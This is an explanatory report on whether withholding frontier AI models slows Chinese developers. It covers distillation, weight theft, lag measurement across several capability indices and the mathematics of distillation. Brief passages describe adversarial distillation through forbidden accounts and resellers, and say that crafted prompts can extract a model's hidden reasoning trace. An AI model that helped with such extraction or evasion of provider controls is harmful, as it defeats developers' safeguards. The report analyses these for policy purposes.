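# Does withholding frontier AI models slow rival states?

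## What withholding a model means and how a rival could still catch up

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In 2026 the leading ones come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Developers usually sell access to their models over the internet, but sometimes they withhold a finished model, which means keeping it from the public or from certain users, either by choice or because a government orders it. One motive is safety, since a model that finds software flaws can help criminals as well as engineers. Another is national advantage, since some argue that rival states will stay behind for longer if they cannot use the best American models. The rival they mean is almost always China.

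The fullest statement of this claim is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have the talent but too little computing power, and that they keep up by smuggling restricted American chips or renting them abroad, and by training their own models on the answers of American ones. If Washington closed both loopholes, it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", compared with a present lead that Anthropic puts at several months at least. That figure covers chips and model access together, so it does not separate out the effect of withholding models. Anthropic also sells the models whose copying it wants to stop. The White House shares the concern about copying. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial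 scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, makes a more modest claim: "Even if restriction ultimately fails, it fails slowly."

Most doubters think restriction has some effect, but a small one. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that limiting the release of American models would be "a temporary setback for some labs". Xu says small independent developers copy answers because they lack good training data, while those inside large firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance have data from the parent company's other businesses. China could also build an industry to supply data to the independent developers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding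 on American AI*, favours sanctions on developers that use fraud to gain access to American models, but expects that ending the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, because Chinese developers do serious research of their own. Mark Jamison objects to the strategy itself, arguing in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) that America has led in technology by making its inventions indispensable abroad, which it cannot do while keeping them at home.

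### How a model is made and what a customer receives

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model processes huge amounts of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next. Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The trained weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model.

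Post-training then refines the model for particular skills. Developers first train it to imitate high-quality solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, they give it hard tasks, such as repairing a program, and reward successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to use the strategies that worked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, although more computing power in pre-training still helps. This shift matters to anyone hoping to copy a model, because a student model can imitate somebody else's solutions but has to make its own attempts in reinforcement learning.

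All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use for experiments, training and running models. Experiments take the largest share, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) combined.

Most businesses use a frontier model through an API, which lets their programs send it questions and receive answers. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers also do not see the probability the model assigned to each word it could have written. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and in its original form the new model was trained to match those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really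 matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not expose enough information for this, so copiers have to work from the text alone. Many American developers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer, though CNAS warns that cleverly written prompts can still get a model to reveal it.

The provider sees a customer's questions, payment details, network address and pattern of use over time, and it can close a suspicious account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the provider seeing how they use it.

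### Degrees of access

Between total secrecy and free publication lie several intermediate settings. From the most closed to the most open, they run as follows.

| Degree of access | Who can question the model | What a rival could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Nothing, short of theft |
| Vetted partners | Selected companies or agencies | Answers that a partner leaks |
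| Public except some countries | Anyone outside the blocked countries | Answers, by way of false accounts or resellers |
| Public with the reasoning trace hidden | Anyone | Final answers in bulk |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | The model itself |

Developers already use all of these settings. Lambert notes that the leading ones keep some models for internal use, to generate training data for the models they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for what ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes as defensive security work. Claude models are officially unavailable in China. For eighteen days in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access by nationality instead, requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce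 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model and said it rivalled the leading American models in coding and general reasoning. Such releases weaken the case for withholding. In an interview that month for *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* (Chen and LaMattina, 2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center argued that limits on access to American models will not stop bad actors while Chinese open models keep advancing.

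The settings can overlap, since a developer may block some countries and hide the reasoning trace from everyone else. Some are also easier to reverse than others. A developer can later open up a restricted model or shut down an API, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Three ways to catch up

In distillation, a rival sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. This is called adversarial distillation when the rival does it on a large scale through access that the owner has forbidden. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of it in February 2026. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the rival needs only the model's replies. Withholding a model protects at least that model from being distilled, and distillation is the route to catching up that most advocates of restriction have in mind. The rival still needs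 chips to train its own model.

A rival that steals a model's weights can use the whole model without training it, if it has the hardware. Although keeping fewer copies in fewer places should make theft harder, withholding does little to prevent it, because even a model that only the developer's staff can use sits on servers that a spy or disloyal employee might reach. Developers therefore protect weights by other means, such as cybersecurity and programmes to detect insiders who leak.

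The rival can also do the research itself, helped by ideas that spread as researchers change employers, talk to one another and work out methods from public information. Epoch AI also describes a psychological effect that it compares to the four-minute mile: once one developer shows that something is possible, others put effort into reproducing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. Restricting who can use a model doesn't stop researchers from publishing papers or changing employers. Complete secrecy would at least keep rivals from learning that a capability is possible, but a developer that announces a powerful model and then withholds it has already revealed this.

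### Lag, delay and the fastest route

Lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and a rival's release of a model with equal measured ability. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the top Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Delay is the number of extra months that a restriction adds before the rival reaches a given ability. Analysts can estimate lag, at least roughly, because both models exist. Delay is harder to estimate because it requires comparing the rival's progress with and without the restriction, and only one of these can be observed.

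Arguments about withholding often confuse the size of a rival's lag with the effect of withholding on it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls, and treats this as evidence that such controls cannot preserve a lead. But the gap might have closed sooner without them. Nor does a long lag show that withholding works, since a developer with a tenth of the compute would probably trail even if nothing were withheld. Withholding also distorts the measurement of the lag. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival matches it in August. The lag should be counted from the model's completion, which makes it seven months, rather than from its release, which makes it one.

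A direct test of delay would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS considers this infeasible because analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The closest available evidence is a delayed release. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and had not done so. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought that new American limits on overseas computing power could push the launch into 2027. Two anonymous sources reported the missed date, but only one of them explained it, and nobody can yet say how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

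A simple model helps to put bounds on such estimates. Assume that the rival tries every route and arrives by whichever finishes first. Then:

**delay = arrival time if withheld − arrival time if released**

In an invented example, a rival could match a frontier model through distillation 6 months after the model is ready, through its own research after 12 months, or through theft after 24. If the developer releases the model, the rival catches up in month 6. If the developer withholds it permanently, the rival can't distill it and catches up through research in month 12, a delay of six months. If research took only seven months, the delay would be one month. If it took five, there would be no delay, because research would be faster than distillation anyway. Withholding can't delay a rival by more than the gap between the blocked route and the next fastest one.

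Withholding also cannot delay a rival by more months than it lasts. If the developer in the example releases the model after two months, distillation finishes in month 8, a delay of two months. If it waits nine months, distillation could not finish until month 15, but the rival's own research succeeds before then, so the delay is still six months. Another company can also cut the withholding period short by releasing a comparable model, which the rival can then distil.

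Fixed dates are a simplification, because nobody knows in advance when a theft will succeed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, still assumes that the rival arrives by the first route to finish, but treats each finishing time as random. Every route has a rate, the probability of success per unit of time, and its average time is one divided by that rate. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. In the example, the rates are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/24 per month, which sum to 7/24, so the rival arrives after 3.4 months on average. That is sooner than the average for any single route, because any of them might finish early. Without distillation, the sum falls to 3/24 and the average rises to eight months. The expected delay is therefore about 4.6 months, instead of the six months found with fixed dates.

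Chance can also lengthen the average delay. If the example excludes theft, the average arrival goes from four months with distillation to twelve without it, a delay of eight months. The ceiling still holds for the dates on which the routes finish, but it fails for averages because distillation will sometimes succeed very early while research takes years, and those cases weigh heavily. Commey offers the constant rate as a tractable but rough benchmark. It allows a rival to arrive the day after a release, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a new training run might take three months even for a developer that already knows the method.

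A larger difficulty is that, in practice, progress on one route helps with the others. An employee of the AI company Zyphra writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic says that Chinese developers also use American models as tools in their own AI research. If so, cutting off access also slows the rival's own research, and the delay could exceed the difference in time between the routes.

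Other effects shorten the delay. A rival that loses an easy route has reason to put more money and people into the others, and in Commey's equations this extra effort recovers some, but never all, of the lost speed. CNAS also notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil from that developer's model. A restriction that holds back most Chinese developers but misses one may therefore cause little delay.

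## Measuring how far behind the rival is

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators said it was a couple of weeks behind the best American models, while others said about six months. They disagreed about which tests count and how to convert a difference in test scores into months. Anyone who wants to measure how much a restriction has delayed a rival has to settle both questions first.

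Developers and outside testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A single benchmark is a poor guide because it covers a narrow skill and stops separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale of ability, then look for the date on which the leading country reached the rival's current score.

### Epoch AI's index

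The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the assumptions that each model has one level of general ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how steeply scores rise around that level. Epoch AI estimates all of these together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided each model has at least four results. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

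Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model so far and finding the most recent American record-holder that was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that American model came out. For example, Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-5.3 Codex set an American record of 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. K3 beat GPT-5.3 Codex but scored more than a point below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag on K3's release date was 5.3 months, counted from 5 February.

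Epoch AI repeated this measurement for every day since 2023 and found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that held the record in that period was American. The average uses scores up to December 2025.

The maximum lag depends heavily on one model, GPT-4, which topped the index for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for much more than three months. When a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, the lag was therefore counted from GPT-4's release. On the scores of September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, a lag of 15 months. Three months later, Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lag of only three months. This drop overstates Alibaba's progress, because the top American score had barely risen while GPT-4 led, so a small gain in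 score cut the lag by many months.

The gap in points avoids this problem but has others. The table uses the September 2026 scores and the matching rule described above.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | InternLM-7B (102.2) | 24 | No match in the index |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3 | 4.3 |
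| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7 | 7.1 |
| 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 11 | 6.5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5 | 5.3 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5 | 6.2 |

Chinese developers closed most of the gap between 2023 and January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models. The gap then widened until spring 2026, and K3 roughly halved it. The 2023 figure is the least certain. The 90% interval for InternLM-7B runs from 92 to 109, and Alibaba's Qwen-14B had cut the gap to 14 points by 24 September 2023.

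The November 2025 figure has changed since it first appeared, because adding new results means refitting the whole index, which can change old models' scores too. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking was nine points in the earlier fit and is now seven. The lag also grows every day until the rival sets its next record, so it rose by almost a month between July and August 2026 even though the two leading models stayed the same. Measurements taken on the day of a Chinese launch will show the lag near its lowest.

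A second estimate, from Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is nearly the same as the gap between the two countries. The drop from seven months to four doesn't necessarily mean the lag has shrunk, because the two estimates use different matching rules. This one counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled scores and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When it required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

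Under the lenient rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag. The average gap over the same months was eight points, or almost seven months of American progress, since American records have been rising by 14 points a year. An earlier analysis of open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months, so the four-month estimate for early 2026 suggests that the lag grew slightly.

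### CAISI and item response theory

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, runs the tests itself and puts the results on one scale with item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for exams in which students answer questions of unequal difficulty. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

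**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

This is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. The formula then becomes:

**odds = p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)**

The ratio between two models' odds of success on a task doesn't depend on how difficult the task is. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 200-point lead has roughly three times the weaker model's odds, and one with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds.

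Suppose model A stands 400 points above model B, which means A's odds of solving any given task are 10 times B's. On a task that B solves half the time, B's odds are 1 to 1, so A's are 10 to 1 and A succeeds 91% of the time. On a harder task that B solves one time in ten, B's odds are 1 to 9, so A's are 10 to 9 and A succeeds 53% of the time. A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures.

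DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. To turn scores into months, CAISI draws one trend line through the American record-holders and another through the Chinese ones, then measures how many months apart they are. It concluded on 1 May 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, performing much like GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI gives error margins for the scores but not for the eight-month estimate.

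Epoch AI's index, which uses a partly different set of tests, gives some independent support for the match between V4 Pro and GPT-5, scoring them 149.2 and 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0. V4 Pro lagged by eight months, but Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model that week on that index, had a lag about two months shorter.

CAISI's follow-up in July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, performed like GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. An earlier CAISI evaluation is harder to convert into a lag. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and judged it weaker at software engineering and cyber tasks than both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old. But K2 Thinking beat both models on one of the two mathematics tests. A single lag is an average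 over skills in which the rival may be much closer or much further behind.

### Matching models on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives models its own hacking tasks, rather than using a common scale, and finds which older closed model did about as well as each open-weight one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks are 70 separate problems, from ones that a person with a general technical background could solve to ones that need ten years of experience. Each model gets five attempts at every problem. In the cyber ranges, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

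On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro performed like one from five months earlier. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months old. UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

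UK AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because it has only a few simulated attack ranges. A model that stalls halfway through one may lack hacking skill, or it may lose track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so those models probably look slightly weaker than they are. The gap narrowed before anyone had tried to match the large jump in cyber ability that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

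Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, measured how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human, and put open models about 5.7 months behind. These figures are all weak evidence of general ability, but the cyber lag matters for withholding because developers have cited cyber risk as a reason to hold models back.

### Kimi K3: from weeks to six months

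The methods disagree most about K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave K3 57 points on its index on 17 July 2026. That put it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its predecessor, K2.6, had scored 44. K3 came first on a test of automating office software, with 53%, and second to Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects. But its hallucination rate, a measure of confident wrong answers, rose from 39% to 51%. K3 cost $0.94 a task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

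Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model with 51 points or more on the same index. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis counted six developers at that level, two of them Chinese.

Judging by such results, K3 looks weeks behind. It appeared seven weeks after Opus 4.8 and five weeks after Fable 5. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, who had argued for sanctions on developers that copy American models, as writing that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) more cautiously put the gap at "just a few months".

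*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag in several ways. One is to find the American models just above and just below K3 and count the months since each came out. Another is to fit a trend to each country's record-holding models and measure the distance between the two curves.

| Way of measuring | K3's lag in months |
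|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI index, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI index, trends | 6.1 |

Trends reduce the effect of chance in release timing, but they average new results with months of older ones, so they overstate K3's lag if it is a real leap. If K3 is instead an outlier that other Chinese developers will take a while to match, comparing it with neighbouring models makes China as a whole look less far behind than it is.

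The measured gap depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which therefore measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. K3 is strong at both, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. The benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish have a similar slant. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but 24 of the 35 involved images or agent work, and none seriously tested mathematics or long documents. None tested cyber skills either, and a joint British and American test later found K3 well below the newest American models in that area (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

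When scaling01 wrote, K3 had only a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch index. The later score of 157.3 lies between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months stands. But the 90% interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of the interval, K3 would match GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025 and be 7.1 months behind, and at the top it would match GPT-5.4 Pro and be 4.4 months behind. Uncertainty about the score alone therefore gives a range of roughly four to seven months, which doesn't account for any problems with the index itself.

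All these figures look backwards, giving the time since the leader had what the rival has now. Someone who wants to protect a lead cares more about how long the rival will need to reach what the leader has now, and the two are equal only if both sides keep the same pace. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That lag of 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14, is roughly twice the backward figure. The forecast used K3's lower preliminary score, so its lag is probably somewhat too long. Such extrapolations are fragile in any case. The same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index.

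### Results since August 2026

No Chinese model had passed K3 on the Epoch index by mid-August. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, scoring 156.4 on 2 August, and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2 on 13 August.

The two results from the autumn are narrower, and neither supports a lag of weeks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, includes a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. On 16 October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber skills, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the best of them.

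Some newer tests are too hard to use for estimating the lag. *DAYJOB* is a benchmark of professional tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first, passing 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Among the Chinese models, K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Hy4 Preview passed 1.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 0.8%, below two of the Chinese models. When one side scores close to zero, nobody can tell how long ago the other side was at that level.

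Epoch AI's trend gives a rough estimate of how far behind a newer Chinese model is. Extended beyond the data, it puts the American record at about 169 points in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. The trend was just below 162 six months earlier, so a Chinese model released in December would need about 162 points to keep the lag at six months. K3's 157 points would by then be about ten months behind the American trend.

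### What the measurements miss

Withholding distorts the measured gap because an index can include only models that outsiders have been able to test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that leading developers do not always release their best ones. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the selected partners did. Mythos Preview has no score in the index, but scaling01 used Anthropic's figures to estimate one of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The first public American model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If the February version was as good as the April one, which is uncertain, American developers reached 161 two months earlier than the index shows, and a Chinese model that reaches 161 will appear two months less far behind than it is.

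This error does not affect K3's lag, because K3 scored well below 161. But the lag still leaves out whatever time GPT-5.3 Codex spent inside OpenAI before its release. Longer safety testing at American developers could add another month, in scaling01's judgement. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would have the opposite effect, but there is little evidence on this.

The distortion grows as developers withhold more. If American developers had released nothing after GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, K3 would have appeared only 1.2 points behind, and the next Chinese model to pass 158.6 would have seemed to take the lead, even if much stronger American models existed in private. Withholding can therefore lengthen the real lead while shrinking the published one, so critics who cite the shrinking published lead as proof that the policy failed may be wrong.

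Training aimed at benchmarks also tends to flatter the rival. A developer can practise on tasks that resemble a public test until the score rises faster than the underlying ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and thinks this is the likely reason. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months. The gap between those two numbers shows up in the scores of individual tests:

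| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles with tasks kept largely private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, moving programs between languages, not public | 78% | 44% |

Practice on public tests is only one explanation for this pattern. The mathematics test is too easy for both models to show a large difference between them. Selection also matters, because DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. Z.AI's claims for GLM-5.2 were also higher than CAISI's results. The company placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old, but CAISI measured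 it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Private tests help with this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. PortBench belongs to the US government, and the department that runs CAISI also decides which American models foreigners may use. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or rerun them on a Chinese model. Small choices about set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt its developer recommended. Reassuringly, CAISI reproduced the developers' published scores on a public test before relying on its own set-up, and UK AISI, using its own hacking tasks, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to Opus 4.6's. Private tests do not always go against Chinese models either, since K3 came second on the office-project test.

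A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability widens. Epoch AI calculates that American records on the index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards, so a seven-month lag has grown from 3.5 points to about 8. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. By this rule, a rival seven months behind used to manage tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader could, and now manages tasks about a third as long.

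Faster progress makes the lag easier to measure. An error of one index point used to change the estimated lag by two months and now changes it by less than one month.

### How to state a lag

A usable statement of the lag names the models, the date, the scale and the matching rule. For K3 it might read: "On 16 July 2026 the best Chinese model was about five months behind the best published American models on the Epoch index, with a range of four to seven months because its score is uncertain." The statement should also give the gap in points, about five, so that readers can see the size of the difference in ability, and the direction of the known errors. Unreleased American models and training aimed at public tests both suggest that the true lag was longer. The Artificial Analysis result suggests that it was shorter for everyday office and coding work, perhaps two or three months.

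Percentage gaps in scores are a poor measure of how far behind a rival is. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index as finding a 2.7% gap between the top models of the two countries. That figure can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores rise. On the Epoch index, K3 was about 3% below Fable 5 but still roughly five months behind. The zero of that scale is also arbitrary, so the percentage is not meaningful.

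In judging a restriction, the width of the range matters as much as its middle. If a restriction delayed Chinese developers by two months, the measured lag would rise from five months to seven. That increase is within the error margin of a single model's score, and the lag also moves by that much when a new Chinese model appears, regardless of US policy. Comparing lags before and after a restriction could therefore detect a delay of a year, but could not reliably detect one of two months.

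## How training on another model's answers works and how much it helps

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. A group of neural networks that pool their predictions is usually more accurate than a single network, but it costs too much to run for large numbers of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained one small network to behave like the whole group. Developers who copy a rival's model through an API also call this distillation, but their method is cruder because they see far less of the model they are copying.

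### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

**pᵢ = e^(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ / T)**

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the differences between unlikely words affect the student's training more.

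Suppose a model has to complete "She poured the tea into the" with one of three words. The table shows the teacher's probabilities and those of two students partway through training.

| Word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student A, T = 2 | Student B, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 3.9 | 91% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| mug | 1.4 | 7% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| vase | 0 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

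The loss measures how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p, with both at the raised temperature:

**loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ**

Student A has a loss of 0.89 and student B 0.93. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have the minimum loss, 0.80. Training moves each word's score in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability for that word and the student's, so B's score for "cup" rises, its score for "vase" falls and its score for "mug" stays the same. If the students were trained only on the correct word, "cup", A and B would have the same loss, even though B ranks "vase" above "mug".

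When the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term with a small weight, λ:

**total loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q(correct word, at T = 1)**

The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the first term's pull on the student's scores by roughly that amount.

On a test of reading handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. A small network also trained to match the large one's probabilities made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which other digits look a little like a 3.

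### What an API customer can copy

Through an API, a copier has only the teacher's text to train on. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the usual loss for this kind of training, which adds up the following over every token of every answer:

**loss = −Σ log P(token the teacher wrote | question and answer so far)**

P is the student's probability. In the tea example, the copier sees "cup", and training pushes the student towards giving "cup" a probability of 100%. But a copier who asked the same question a hundred times would get "cup" about 91 times, "mug" seven times and "vase" twice, and could estimate the teacher's probabilities from those counts. Collecting many answers can therefore make up for the missing probabilities, at least at the start of an answer. This works less well later in an answer, because the copier rarely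 sees two answers with the same beginning.

A copier also can't get the teacher to correct the student's own writing token by token. A developer with the teacher's weights can let the student write an answer and then check what probability the teacher gives each token. This teaches the student how to continue after its own mistakes, which seldom appear in the teacher's text, but it takes more computing. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), one round of training took 197 chip-hours by this method, compared with about 60 for training on stored text, including about 50 to generate the text. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines the method with reinforcement learning. Even with the added work of running the teacher, each step soon took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student learned the teacher's shorter way of reasoning.

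A rival can do all this with an open-weight model but not with Claude or GPT. An open-weight model may therefore be a more useful teacher than its test scores suggest, so a developer may gain less by withholding a closed model that is only somewhat better.

Copied answers are also only part of what a stronger model can provide. CNAS describes four uses:

- **Synthetic examples.** The stronger model invents tasks and solves them, which helps in subjects where good training data is scarce.
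- **Reasoning traces.** The student trains on the working as well as the final answer.
- **Data cleaning.** The stronger model removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors from data that the developer already has.
- **Grading.** The stronger model judges the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

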